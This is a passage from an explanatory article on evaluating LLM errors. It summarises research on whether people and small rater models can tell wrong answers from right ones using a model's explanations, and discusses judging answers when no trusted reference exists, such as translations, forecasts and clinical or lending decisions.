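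An evaluator should not tell the checker how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) found that giving GPT-5.4 the true number raised its score for reporting the right count from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed at 0.20.

### Whether people can judge the answers

Audits, capture-recapture and planted errors all rely on someone recognising a wrong answer, and often the only evidence people have is the model's own explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied how well such explanations let a reader tell whether the answer is right, a property they call *error verifiability*.

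Raters judged each answer once on its own and once with the explanation. Each answer then fell into one of four groups, according to whether it was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. The measure is the share of judgements made with the explanation that were correct, calculated for each group and then averaged with equal weight. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

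In the human part of the study, nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, half of which had been answered wrongly. The students were correct 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. Each condition had about 152 judgements, so the gap is four judgements and could easily be chance. The students worked for a few minutes per problem without scratch paper or outside tools, so the result doesn't show what an expert with reference books could do.

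For everything else, Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models' agreement with the students, corrected for chance, was moderate, at about 0.5. The researchers report that further training and larger models raised accuracy but did not consistently improve verifiability.

On school mathematics, training after the base stage raised the accuracy of Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model, from 32% to 88%. The balanced measure also rose, from 0.74 to 0.84, but only because raters recognised right answers more often (from 67% to 94%, averaging the two groups of right answers). The share of wrong answers they judged correctly fell from 80% to 74%. The sharpest fall came with training on preferences between pairs of answers, which may make wrong explanations more fluent. The share may also have fallen because the model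 now solves the easy problems, so its remaining errors are harder to judge.

The comparison between models shows the same trade-off on MMLU, a set of general exam questions. Each of the last two columns is an average that gives two groups equal weight.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers that raters rejected (%) | Right answers that raters accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56 | 66 | 65 |
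| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 49 | 77 |
| Grok 4 | 72 | 14 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 26 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83 | 16 | 96 |

The raters accepted nearly everything from the stronger models. But the raters are small models that probably know more than OLMo 2 7B and less than DeepSeek-V3. The table may therefore reflect how hard it is to check a more capable model, rather than how stronger models write. The pattern also has exceptions, such as competition mathematics, where Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and raters still rejected about 80% of its wrong answers.

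Rewriting explanations as numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language did not reliably help. Adding expressions of doubt to only the lowest-confidence answers worked no better than adding them to every answer, as one would expect if the model's confidence doesn't predict which answers are wrong.

Two methods did help, both by adding information. For mathematics, the researchers compared the explanation with other answers from the same model and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the balanced measure by 0.02 to 0.08, but it helps little when the model makes the same error every time. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation marked the doubtful ones. This raised the measure by 0.03 to 0.09, but the reader then depends on the second model's judgement as well as the first's.

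### Questions without a trusted answer

For some questions, nobody can yet judge whether an answer is correct. Metzger could measure errors because the Pali passages already had an English translation by Bhikkhu Sujato. The method is meant for texts without one, and its estimates hold for them only if the errors resemble those in the translated texts. A passage may also have several defensible translations, so experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Auditors can still check some details, such as whether a translation drops a name or reverses a negation, but these checks don't settle how to interpret the passage.

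Outcomes eventually show whether forecasts and many practical decisions were right. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 forecasts for the coming year, and 750 come true. The outcomes show that the model was overconfident, even if nobody doubted any of the forecasts beforehand, and they don't depend on another model's opinion. A single failure is very weak evidence of overconfidence, because one in ten forecasts at 90% should fail.

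Outcomes are a less reliable guide to whether a decision was right when the decision affects what happens next. A hospital learns that a model wrongly sent a seriously ill patient home if the patient returns in an ambulance. But if the model wrongly keeps a healthy patient overnight, the patient leaves well the next day and the decision looks sound. A patient may also recover despite a wrong diagnosis. When a bank rejects a loan application on a model's advice, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

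Results that arrive late may apply to a model the developer has already replaced. Some errors, such as a wrong date in a local history, may never have a visible consequence. A hospital can learn more by recording each answer with the model's confidence and later following up a random sample of patients, including those who never came back. Waiting for complaints would mainly reveal the errors that somebody noticed.
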